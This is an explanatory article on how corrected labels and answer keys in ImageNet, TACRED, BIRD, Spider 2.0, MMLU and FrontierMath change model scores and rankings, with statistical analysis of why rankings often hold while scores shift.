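The remaining step was to estimate how models would score if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as the old. Reweighting the images by the votes of the 40 workers cut the average fall from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because 40 votes measure an image's true selection frequency imperfectly. A standard statistical correction reduced the fall to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The last estimate depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but even reweighting alone removes about half of the fall.

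The rest has several possible causes. Some workers are stricter than others, which the correction ignores. ImageNet's images have passed two rounds of human checking, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones have passed only one. Adaptive overfitting may also account for some of it. After the correction, the slope between old and new accuracy is 1.01 instead of 1.13, so a gain in accuracy on the old images comes with a nearly equal gain on the new ones. Engstrom and colleagues studied only ImageNet, and their explanation does not cover CIFAR-10, where Recht and colleagues did not match images by workers' votes.

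### ImageNot

ImageNetV2 has the same classes and source of photographs as ImageNet, and the models tested on it were all trained on ImageNet's training images. That similarity could explain why the order of the models stayed stable. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) therefore introduced a dataset that matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but differs from it in nearly everything else.

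They took images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web. They listed the nouns in its captions using WordNet, the dictionary database that also supplied ImageNet's class names, and dropped those that named an ImageNet class or had too few images. For each remaining noun, they used a language model to compare the captions with the dictionary definition, then put the images with the closest captions into the class without looking at the images to check them.

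The resulting dataset has far more wrong labels than ImageNet. Its classes are also a miscellaneous mix, whereas ImageNet has well over a hundred kinds of dog. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets an image came from was right 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known architectures from scratch on ImageNot. Accuracy ranged from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for EfficientNetV2, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. The models ranked in the same order on both datasets. From best to worst, they were EfficientNetV2, ConvNeXt, Vision Transformer, ResNet-152, Inception V3, DenseNet-161, MobileNetV3, VGG-19 and AlexNet. Their relative improvements over AlexNet were also similar. EfficientNetV2's accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets, and across the nine models these ratios had a correlation of 0.99 between the datasets.

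An experimenter who knows the expected ranking might keep adjusting a disappointing model until it reached its expected place. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt set the same tuning budget for every architecture in advance and started from the published ImageNet settings. They widened the search only if a model failed to train at all.

They conclude that a field working on ImageNot could have made the same advances, but the experiment shows only that architectures that succeeded on ImageNet also succeed on ImageNot. All nine are famous because they did well on ImageNet, so the experiment cannot show whether designs that researchers abandoned because of poor ImageNet scores would have done well on ImageNot.

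Noisy labels made ImageNot worse for training. Salaudeen and Hardt took models trained on ImageNet or ImageNot and retrained only the last layer on CIFAR-10, and the models trained on ImageNet performed notably better. A dataset can therefore be good enough for ranking architectures but still be a poor choice for training a model that someone will use.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), an analysis of what benchmark results can establish, cites LAIONet as another replacement for ImageNet on which models' accuracy fell sharply but their ranking stayed stable. LAIONet recreates ImageNet from web captions.

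### Why the order can hold while scores fall

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical illustration, which they do not present as the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each model has a single skill level $s$. The chance that it classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Averaged over the test set, the model's accuracy is

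$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

A new test set changes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ but not $s$. A larger $s$ gives a higher accuracy for any $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the order cannot change, however far the scores fall.

If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the formula also predicts that every model's score should drop by the same amount once converted back through the S-curve. The published scores come close to this. Among the seven CIFAR-10 models in Recht and colleagues' main results, the best lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5, but on the converted scale all seven fell by between 0.42 and 0.47. The eight ImageNet models in the table above fell by between 0.31 and 0.36.

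This casts doubt on their conclusion, drawn from the smaller losses of the better CIFAR-10 models, that models become more robust as they become more accurate. Near the top of the scale, the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points. A model at 98% could therefore lose less than a model at 86% even if it is just as sensitive to the change in the data.

The illustration assumes that the same images are hard for all models. If models have different strengths, a new mix of images can change their ranking. EVA-02's drop from first place to last on ImageNet's mislabelled images is an extreme case. Salaudeen and Hardt also mention that Kornblith and colleagues found the ranking of ImageNet models carried over only imperfectly to some small, older datasets.

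Closely matched models are the more common problem. A gap of half a point can vanish because one model happens to do slightly better on the new pictures, or because a second training run gives a different result. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained each of their nine architectures on CIFAR-10 three times, the margins of error overlapped for most of the best models. ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNetV2 on both ImageNet and ImageNot when the test images were blurred, cropped or otherwise distorted. Beyer and colleagues also found that accuracy on ImageNet's original labels tracks accuracy on their new labels less closely among the strongest models.

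### Language models with unequal preparation

In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that introduces his book, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they encourage gaming and narrow goals. Researchers also put test sets online and reused them for years, although statistical theory required keeping them locked away. He thinks benchmarks worked anyway because they ranked models reliably, even with poor labels. The essay reports his group's proof that, when the aim is to rank models, collecting one noisy label per item can be the best use of unreliable annotators.

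Hardt is less confident about the present. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview from October, summarises his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". One of his main concerns is that language models learn from different and often secret collections of text, whereas every ImageNet competitor had the same training set. One model may have seen thousands of exercises like those in a benchmark and another hardly any. He compares them to a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a stronger one who did not.

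In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish training a model on the type of question a benchmark uses from contamination, in which the benchmark's own questions end up in the training data. The first is legitimate, but it can make one family of models look better than another when the main difference is how much such training each received. To correct for this, they fine-tune every model, giving it a short extra round of training on the same relevant examples before the test. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, newer models had seemed to perform better than older ones for the same amount of training. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that after this correction, old and new models followed the same trend.

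Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, work first released in 2025, applied the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark twice, first as released and then after fine-tuning each one on that benchmark's training examples. This took 1,464 fine-tuned models. To compare rankings they used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that counts pairs of models:

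$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For the models as released, the average $\tau$ between two benchmarks was 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore ranked an average of 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. After fine-tuning, the average $\tau$ rose to 0.76 and that share fell to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average $\tau$ for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that had been the main outlier, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

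GSM8K and MathQA both consist of mathematics problems, yet $\tau$ between them was only 0.55 before fine-tuning, so different subjects do not explain the original disagreement. After fine-tuning, $\tau$ was 0.84.

The models' new order seems to reflect differences that existed before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that among base models, which have had no training in following instructions, those that predicted ordinary text better before fine-tuning generally got better benchmark results afterwards. This is some evidence against the possibility that fine-tuning created the agreement by making the models more alike.

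Part of that may be due to model size. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a ranking that mostly separates large models from small ones will look much the same on any benchmark. The experiment is weaker evidence about models of equal size, or about today's leading models, which are much larger. The method also requires permission to fine-tune, which developers of closed models may not give.

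It also differs from an ordinary benchmark in measuring how well a model can do after further training. That is what someone who plans to adapt a model to a task needs to know, but someone who will use it as released needs the original score, because better preparation is a real advantage for them.

Fine-tuning needs a training set, which many newer benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. This method needs no separate training examples, and it also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA into closer agreement.

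Equal preparation could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a leaderboard as a game in which each developer decides how much effort to spend on preparing for the test. Under current rules the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that at least one developer can always gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. If the organisers tune every model before testing it, under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

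## Corrected annotations in relation extraction and text-to-SQL

Correcting ImageNet's labels barely changed the overall ranking of models. Some language benchmarks have a much larger share of wrong answers, so correcting them can have a larger effect. An early example is TACRED, a 2017 benchmark for relation extraction. In each of its 106,264 sentences, two phrases are marked, and a system must name the relation between them, such as employer or city of birth, or answer that there is none. Crowd workers chose the labels, and TACRED's creators judged 93.3% of a sample of 300 labels to be correct.

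Researchers score systems on TACRED by F1. It combines precision $P$, the share of the relations named by the system that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the relations in the answer key that the system finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Correct answers of "no relation" do not count toward the F1 score. About 80% of the sentences have that label, so a system that always gave it would have about 80% accuracy but an F1 of zero.

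By 2020 the best systems had an F1 of about 71.5% on TACRED. To find out how much of the remaining error came from the labels, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (*TACRED Revisited*, 2020) ran 49 models and selected the sentences that at least half of them got wrong. Annotators trained in linguistics relabelled these sentences, along with a control group that at least 39 models had got right. In the test set, they changed 49.9% of the labels on the difficult sentences and 8.9% on the control sentences. With the corrected labels, the models' average F1 rose from 62.1% to 70.1%.

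The annotators changed 998 test labels, or 6% of the test set. This moved F1 by eight points because only 3,325 of the 15,509 test sentences had been labelled with a relation. The choice of sentences to recheck also made a rise in F1 more likely, since a model can't lose a point on a sentence it already gets wrong. The changes in the control group mean that models' scores had also included points for matching wrong labels, but Alt and colleagues rechecked few sentences of that kind. An average also doesn't show whether the models' ranking changed.

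Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021), in *Re-TACRED*, had crowd workers relabel the whole dataset, after screening them with tests. The new labels differ from the old ones on 23.9% of the sentences. Stoica and colleagues then trained and tested three models on each version. F1 rose by 14.3 points on average, and the order of the models stayed the same:

| Model | TACRED, all relations | Re-TACRED, all relations | Unchanged relations: old training and test labels | Old training, new test labels | New training and test labels |
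|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 69.7% | 85.3% | 75.0% | 78.9% | 84.9% |
| C-GCN | 66.3% | 80.3% | 72.6% | 74.8% | 79.6% |
| PA-LSTM | 66.2% | 79.4% | 72.3% | 74.8% | 77.6% |

Much of the 14.3-point rise comes from changes to the task. Stoica and colleagues merged some relations, redefined others and removed 14,797 sentences, most of them because annotators had found them especially hard. They also gave a clear label to sentences in which a name and a pronoun refer to the same person, such as "Holly" and "her". These sentences make up nearly 10% of TACRED, and the old guidelines were ambiguous about them. The F1 of C-GCN and PA-LSTM on the relation that now covers them rose from zero to about 88%.

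The last three columns of the table leave out every relation whose definition changed. On the remaining relations, the new test labels alone raised F1 by 2.2 to 3.9 points, and retraining on the new labels added another 2.8 to 6.0. SpanBERT, which was pretrained on large amounts of text before being trained on TACRED, scored highest every time. It also gained the most, so its lead over C-GCN across all relations grew from 3.4 points to 5.0.

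The order of the two weaker models did change within some relation categories. PA-LSTM led C-GCN in four of seven categories on the old data but trailed it in all seven on the new data. Three of those leads were less than half a point. The fourth, on relations between two people, was 10 points and became a one-point deficit. This category includes the sentences with pronouns, so the new definition probably explains most of that change.

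### What counts as an error in text-to-SQL

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. One of its main benchmarks is BIRD. The BIRD paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, reports more than 12,751 questions about 95 databases, on subjects from hockey to healthcare. Each question comes with a reference query written by an annotator, and often with a hint that explains a term. The benchmark's software runs a system's query and the reference query on the database and scores the system on whether the results match.

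Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked two benchmarks. BIRD Mini-Dev is a selection of 498 distinct questions from BIRD's public development set, called Dev. Spider 2.0-Snow has longer queries, written for the commercial data platform Snowflake, and 121 of its 547 reference queries are public. Jin and colleagues sorted the errors into four types, and one question can have several:

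| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the question | Latitude and longitude swapped | 77 | 37 |
| The query does not fit the database | Lap times sorted as text, which puts 11 minutes before 2 | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator's subject knowledge is wrong | "K-12" read as grades 1 to 12 | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
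| Questions with at least one error | | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

The swapped coordinates come from a question about the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf north of Qatar. Snowflake takes the longitude first, but the annotator wrote the latitude first. The reference query therefore returns weather for north-western Ukraine, and a system that puts the numbers in the right order is marked wrong.

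The "K-12" question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The annotator's hint equates those grades with "K-12", and the reference query uses a column of K-12 enrolment. But the K stands for kindergarten, so the column includes pupils the question excludes. Following the hint earns the point, so a system that corrects the mistake may lose it.

The audit started with an AI agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, that ran test queries on each database and wrote a report on each annotation, at an average cost of $0.44 per question on BIRD. It flagged 274 of the 498 Mini-Dev questions. Two of the researchers independently checked each flagged question, and all four discussed any disagreements. They confirmed errors in 228. They then searched for similar mistakes in questions about the same databases and added the errors that a team at the company Arcwise had found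 earlier, which brought the total to 263. Since they didn't check every unflagged question in full, they may have missed some errors.

Other checks of BIRD have found fewer errors. Arcwise had listed 161 in Mini-Dev, or 32.3%. While developing a text-to-SQL system for *MCI-SQL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) corrected 412 of the 1,534 questions in the full Dev set, or 27%. The results differ partly because the checks define errors differently. If ambiguity alone did not count as an error, the higher Mini-Dev rate could fall to as little as 37%, because up to 78 of the 263 questions may have no other fault.

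Even specialists can get a correction wrong. In their preprint, Jin and colleagues counted every Formula 1 driver with a "+n Lap" status, meaning n laps behind the leader, as having finished the race. In the published version, they count only those who completed at least 90% of the winner's distance.

A rate of 52.8% also doesn't mean that half of the reference queries are wrong. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) describes two corrected versions of Mini-Dev that the same research group later released. One keeps the original questions and hints and replaces 80 of the 498 reference queries (16%). The other also corrects questions and hints, and replaces 132 queries (27%).

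### Sixteen systems on 100 corrected questions

To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the Dev set and corrected the 48 in which they found errors. They rewrote 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 hints. For six questions they also added rows to the database, because a faulty query happened to return the right result on the existing data. Then they tested all 16 systems from BIRD's leaderboard that had public code and that they could run. Most combine a language model with extra steps, such as picking relevant columns or choosing among several candidate queries.

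Twelve systems improved and four got worse. The changes ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 19, or from -7% to 31% of the original score. Here are eight of the systems, with ranks in brackets. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers corrected only the reference queries:

| System | Original | Fully corrected | Only reference queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
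| CHESS | 62% (7) | 81% (1) | 80% (1) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 81% (1) | 75% (3) |
| Alpha-SQL | 65% (5) | 78% (3) | 76% (2) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 75% (5) | 70% (10) |
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 71% (7) | 69% (13) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 69% (11) | 71% (7) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 68% (13) | 75% (3) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 52% (16) | 58% (15) |

CHESS rose from joint 7th to joint 1st, and the previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to 7th. MAC-SQL climbed nine places, while GSR and OpenSearch-SQL each dropped nine.

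Some of CHESS's gain comes from correcting a common annotation error, counting duplicates. One question asks what percentage of the playing cards without a "power" value are available in French. The database has 31,053 such cards, of which 14,892 have a French translation, so the answer is 48%. The annotator's query counted each card once for every language it appears in, which gave 13%. CHESS got the point only after the correction. It gained points on 12 questions where only the reference query had changed, and in five of them the annotator had counted duplicates.

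Other systems had made the same mistakes as the annotators. On three questions, correcting the reference query gave CHESS a point and took one away from SFT CodeS-15B. On two of the three, SFT CodeS-15B had counted duplicates, as the annotator had, and so had earned points it didn't deserve. The correction formula in the first section subtracts such points.

Training may explain why some systems reproduce the annotators' habits. The four of the 16 systems that use models fine-tuned for text-to-SQL gained an average of 2 points from the full correction, while the other 12 gained an average of 10. The difference is nearly as large when only the reference queries change. The models trained on ImageNet's labels likewise did worse on mislabelled images than models trained mainly on captions and web data. Fine-tuned text-to-SQL systems also tend to use smaller language models, but size can't be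 the whole explanation, because Alpha-SQL uses a mid-sized open model without fine-tuning and gained 13 points.

### How far to trust the new order

With 100 questions, each is worth one percentage point, and a score near 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. After correction, eight of the 16 systems scored between 68% and 71%, filling ranks 7 to 13. GSR's nine-place fall is therefore less serious than it looks. Its score rose by two points, and three more correct answers would have tied it with Contextual-SQL for 7th place.

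Jin and colleagues also report two rank correlations. The first, 0.85, compares the systems' order on the 100 original questions with their order on the full, uncorrected Dev set, and suggests that the 100 questions represent the benchmark reasonably well. The second, 0.32, compares the systems' order on the 100 questions before and after correction. Nobody has run the 16 systems on a corrected version of all 1,534 questions, so there is no before-and-after correlation for the full set.

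The second correlation has a p-value of 0.23, meaning that if the two orders were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up 23% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show whether the orders are related. Treating the 16 systems as a random sample gives a rough 95% interval from -0.2 to 0.7, or from a slight reversal to fairly strong agreement.

Rewording the questions could also have favoured some systems. One original question asked which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, without specifying the year or whether to give the driver's name or number. The corrected question specifies both, so it is easier to answer as well as having a better answer key. The test that changed only the reference queries avoids this problem, and the ranking still changed a lot. The rank correlation between the original ranking and this one, calculated from the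 preprint's scores, is about 0.39. CHESS came first again and Contextual-SQL fell to 13th.

GSR, however, moved up one place in this test instead of dropping nine. The two corrected rankings have a correlation of only 0.59, so how the benchmark is repaired also affects the order.

The clearest result is that correcting the annotations reversed the order of CHESS and Contextual-SQL. Contextual-SQL led by 11 points on the original questions, but trailed by 10 after the full correction and by 11 when only the reference queries changed. A swing of more than 20 points on the same questions is hard to explain by a few lucky answers. A reversal was also far more possible here than on ImageNet, because 41 of 100 reference queries were replaced, while Northcutt and colleagues corrected about 3% of the ImageNet labels.

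Even so, the result applies to the systems as Jin and colleagues ran them. Because of cost or access, they ran several with a different language model from the one used for the leaderboard entry. They ran CHESS, for example, with GPT-4o instead of a Google model.

The choice of language model may matter a lot. Zhu and Choi later compared leading open-source systems on the corrected versions of Mini-Dev, which have about five times as many questions as the earlier corrected set of 100. OpenSearch-SQL, running on the newer GPT-5.2, was the strongest of the earlier systems. It beat GenaSQL, which had been 12 points ahead of it on the 100 corrected questions. CHESS does not appear to have been among the leading systems in that comparison.

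In an earlier study of questions from several of BIRD's databases, *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024) also found that scoring systems against corrected queries changed their ranking. Language models with a plain prompt and no worked examples overtook the most advanced prompting methods of the time.

### Revisions by the benchmarks' makers

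The BIRD team has corrected the Dev set more than once. In September 2023 it released a cleaner version, which raised GPT-4's score from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%. GPT-4's lead shrank from 9.1 points to 6.9. The team then announced significant updates to Mini-Dev in July 2025 (BIRD, 2025). Jin and colleagues had audited the first version, so their 52.8% figure does not apply to the current one.

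A larger revision followed in November 2025, two months before Jin and colleagues' paper. According to BIRD (2025), a team led by five doctoral researchers reviewed every Dev question and revised questions, hints and queries. BIRD's makers thank Arcwise, among others, for suggestions. They call ambiguity "an inherent feature of natural language", whereas Jin and colleagues count an ambiguous question as an annotation error. BIRD's makers plan to add a setting in which systems can ask the user what a question means.

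They also published new scores for 16 language models on the revised Dev set and on BIRD's hidden test set. The models rank in nearly the same order on both sets, with a rank correlation of about 0.93. This is partly because their scores vary widely, from 37% for a small Llama model to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro on the revised Dev set, and large gaps are hard to reverse. The announcement doesn't include these models' scores on the old Dev set, so readers can't tell from it whether the revision changed their order.

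Spider 2.0's makers reworded 71 of the 121 checked questions in July 2025. Jin and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the error rate fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%. The rewording also introduced errors in six questions. One of these questions now defines the percentage of motorcyclist deaths as deaths divided by collisions, which could exceed 100% if some collisions kill more than one rider. The makers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after the audit, so the 62.8% figure is also out of date.

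BIRD's human baseline raises a further doubt about how many of its answers are wrong. On the hidden test set, data engineers and database students matched the reference results on 92.96% of the questions. If 41% of those reference queries were faulty, as in the sample of 100, the testers must have matched the results of faulty queries on at least 34% of the questions. Perhaps the hidden test set is cleaner, or many faulty queries return the right result anyway. The testers may also have read the questions and hints the same way the annotators did.

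The same uncertainty affects claims that AI has reached human level on this task. Zhu and Choi's best system scored 93.0% on the version of Mini-Dev with only the queries corrected and 94.2% on the fully corrected one. Both scores are slightly above the human figure, but the human testers answered different questions and were scored against the original answer key.

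## Wrong answer keys in MMLU and FrontierMath

Exam questions are harder to audit than text-to-SQL answers, because someone who knows the subject has to check each question, while running a query on the database can expose a faulty SQL answer. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, economics and virology. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2020, and it became a standard test for language models. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) criticizes the often inconsistent ways developers produced their MMLU scores, and reports scores obtained with the same simple prompts for every model.

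Standard prompts don't fix a wrong answer key. Students gathered MMLU's questions from free online sources and left little record of how. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes errors ranging from badly framed questions to copying mistakes, where the source gives B as the answer and MMLU gives C. Fourteen experts rechecked 3,000 questions by hand for a corrected set called MMLU-Redux, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. One answer recommended sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. A later edition of MMLU-Redux covers 5,700 questions, and its makers estimate that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error, counting unclear wording as well as wrong keys.

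### What agreement among models reveals

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used models' answers to find suspect keys. Their preprint of 1 December 2026 compares the answers that 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave to 5,406 MMLU questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

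MMLU-Redux had already found the answer key wrong on 34 of the 69 questions. Yue and Vance found it wrong on 29 of the other 35 and left six unresolved. The key was therefore wrong on all 63 settled questions, and the models' shared answer was right on 61 of them. Of the other two settled questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the second the experts chose a different option from the models.

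One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Agreement among models is informative because a four-option question has three wrong options, and models making unrelated mistakes would rarely all pick the same one. But real models are trained on overlapping text and can make the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement isn't proof, and people still have to check the answer.

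Unanimity also misses many errors. The 5,406 questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had corrected, and all 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of them, or 40%. An error is missed if even one model gives the same wrong answer as the key. If each of the 12 models independently had a 93% chance of answering such a question correctly, all 12 would do so only 42% of the time. Models may also repeat the wrong key, perhaps because they saw it in training.

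If unanimity catches 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 it caught imply a total of roughly 158, or 2.9% of the 5,406 questions. The true number could be higher or lower, because the errors that MMLU-Redux's experts noticed may not be typical.

Correcting only the 63 keys can't change the order of the 12 models, because they all gave the same answer to each of those questions. Each model gains 61 correct answers, or 1.1 percentage points. Only correcting errors that this method misses could change their order. On ImageNet, by contrast, using models to select the items for checking favoured some networks.

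*From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of 12 models on medical questions, includes a broader audit. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the keys of 612 questions without seeing the tested models' answers. On 94 of the questions that no model had solved, at least eight models gave the same rejected answer. The audit upheld an objection to the question or its key in 59 of these, and in 45 Claude's own answer matched the models'.

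The audit also covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. It upheld objections to 60 of these, but found only four wrong keys and two outdated ones. Another 39 questions were ambiguous or flawed, and 15 had a second answer that was just as defensible. So when disagreement between good models exposed a problem, it was usually an unclear question, which a different answer key would not fix.

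Removing all 125 questions with upheld objections raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two previously tied DeepSeek models ended up 0.3 points apart. Some of the rise was inevitable because the audit focused on questions that models got wrong. The auditor is also a language model and may share the tested models' mistakes, so clinicians still need to review the flagged questions.

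### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Models have to give an exact answer, usually a large number or a complicated expression, which a program compares with the key. When *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark, no model solved more than 2% of the problems. Second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20.

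FrontierMath's first public sample problem contained a formula that made no sense, as the problem's author confirmed in a reply to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. By October 2025, Epoch AI was giving its original estimate of the benchmark's error rate as 7%. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) adds that Epoch then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

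In January 2026 Epoch fixed two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. One had a faulty grader, which had wrongly failed five model versions that solved the problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid.

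Version 2 came out on 12 June 2026, after a human review. The changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) affect 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Private problems, version 1 | 290 | 48 | 338 |
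| Private problems, version 2 | 285 | 41 | 326 |

Scores come from the private problems. Epoch published the remaining 12, ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4, as examples.

The first estimate was too low by a factor of at least six. Human reviewers can easily overlook a small error when checking problems that take specialists days to solve. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems and compare their solutions with the official ones.

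### How much of the rise the corrections explain

Epoch AI announced version 2 in its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which described model rankings as similar and scores as "higher across the board". For example, GPT-5.5's reported score on Tier 4 rose from 35.4% to 72.5%. Both figures appear in *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, which took the second figure from a leaderboard called LM Council.

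On version 1, 35.4% is 17 of the 48 private problems. On version 2, 72.5% is 29 out of 40, and no whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives that percentage, so one of the 41 problems apparently went unscored.

If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of the removed problems, removing them would raise its score by 6 points, from 17 out of 48 to 17 out of 41, or 41.5%. If it had also failed all 12 of the corrected problems and now solved every one, its score would rise another 29 points to 29 out of 41, or 70.7%. Leaving one failed problem unscored accounts for the last 2 points.

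The changes to Tier 4 can explain practically the whole rise, but only if every one of them helped GPT-5.5. It is more realistic to assume that GPT-5.5 solves corrected problems about as often as unchanged ones. If all 12 corrected problems are private, 29 of the 41 private problems did not change. Solving 17 of those 29 is a rate of 59%, which would give about 24 correct answers on version 2, five fewer than reported.

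The same calculation works for other models with scores on both versions. For version 1, GPT-5 Pro's score is in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gives Epoch's result for GPT-5.2. For version 2, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page has that model's score, and LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* copies GPT-5 Pro's from Epoch's data. It also lists GPT-5.5 Pro's version 1 score, without recording who ran the test. The other figures come from Digital Applied. The "expected" column assumes that each model failed every faulty problem on version 1 and solves corrected problems as often as unchanged ones:

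| Model | Version 1, of 48 | Expected on version 2 | Version 2, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 (13%) | 21% | 8 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 (17%) | 28% | 13 (32%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 (35%) | 59% | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 (40%) | 66% | 32 (78%) |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 23 (48%) | 79% | 31 (76%) |

For three of the five models, the score expected under the simple assumption is within about four points of the actual score. The two GPT-5.5 models scored 12 to 14 points higher than expected. GPT-5.5 Pro solved 13 more problems than before, so even solving all 12 corrected problems would not account for the whole gain.

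Chance probably explains some of this. The scores on version 2 have margins of error of about seven points, and a model doesn't solve the same problems every time. On version 1, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across the two runs. The tests may also have used different settings. The corrected problems may be easier than average for AI, because an AI-assisted review is more likely to catch a wrong key when the AI can solve the problem.

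OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in version 1, with their solutions. If its models had memorised those solutions, their answers would have matched the faulty keys too, and correcting the keys would have lowered their scores. The results of an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also show no sign of memorisation. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved five of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and ten of the 20 that it could not.

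The order of the five models barely changed. GPT-5.5 Pro overtook Google's system by one problem, and Google's system had run on version 1 without the computing limits that applied to the others. The gaps between the weaker and stronger models are too wide for faulty problems to have easily reversed them.

### Right order, wrong level

Version 1 scores were usually good enough for choosing the better of two models, but they greatly understated how much research-level mathematics AI could do. In spring 2026, the best Tier 4 score on version 1 was 48%. The same system solved three quarters of the Tier 4 problems on version 2.

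Epoch drew a conclusion about model ability from the faulty keys. By October 2025, models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once across all runs. Epoch estimated that with more runs this share would level off below 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach for current models. But version 2 fixed or removed 128 problems in these tiers, about as many as the 125 that no model had solved. The two groups may differ, because some errors may not have stopped models from matching the key. Still, many of the unsolved problems were probably impossible to get right because of errors.

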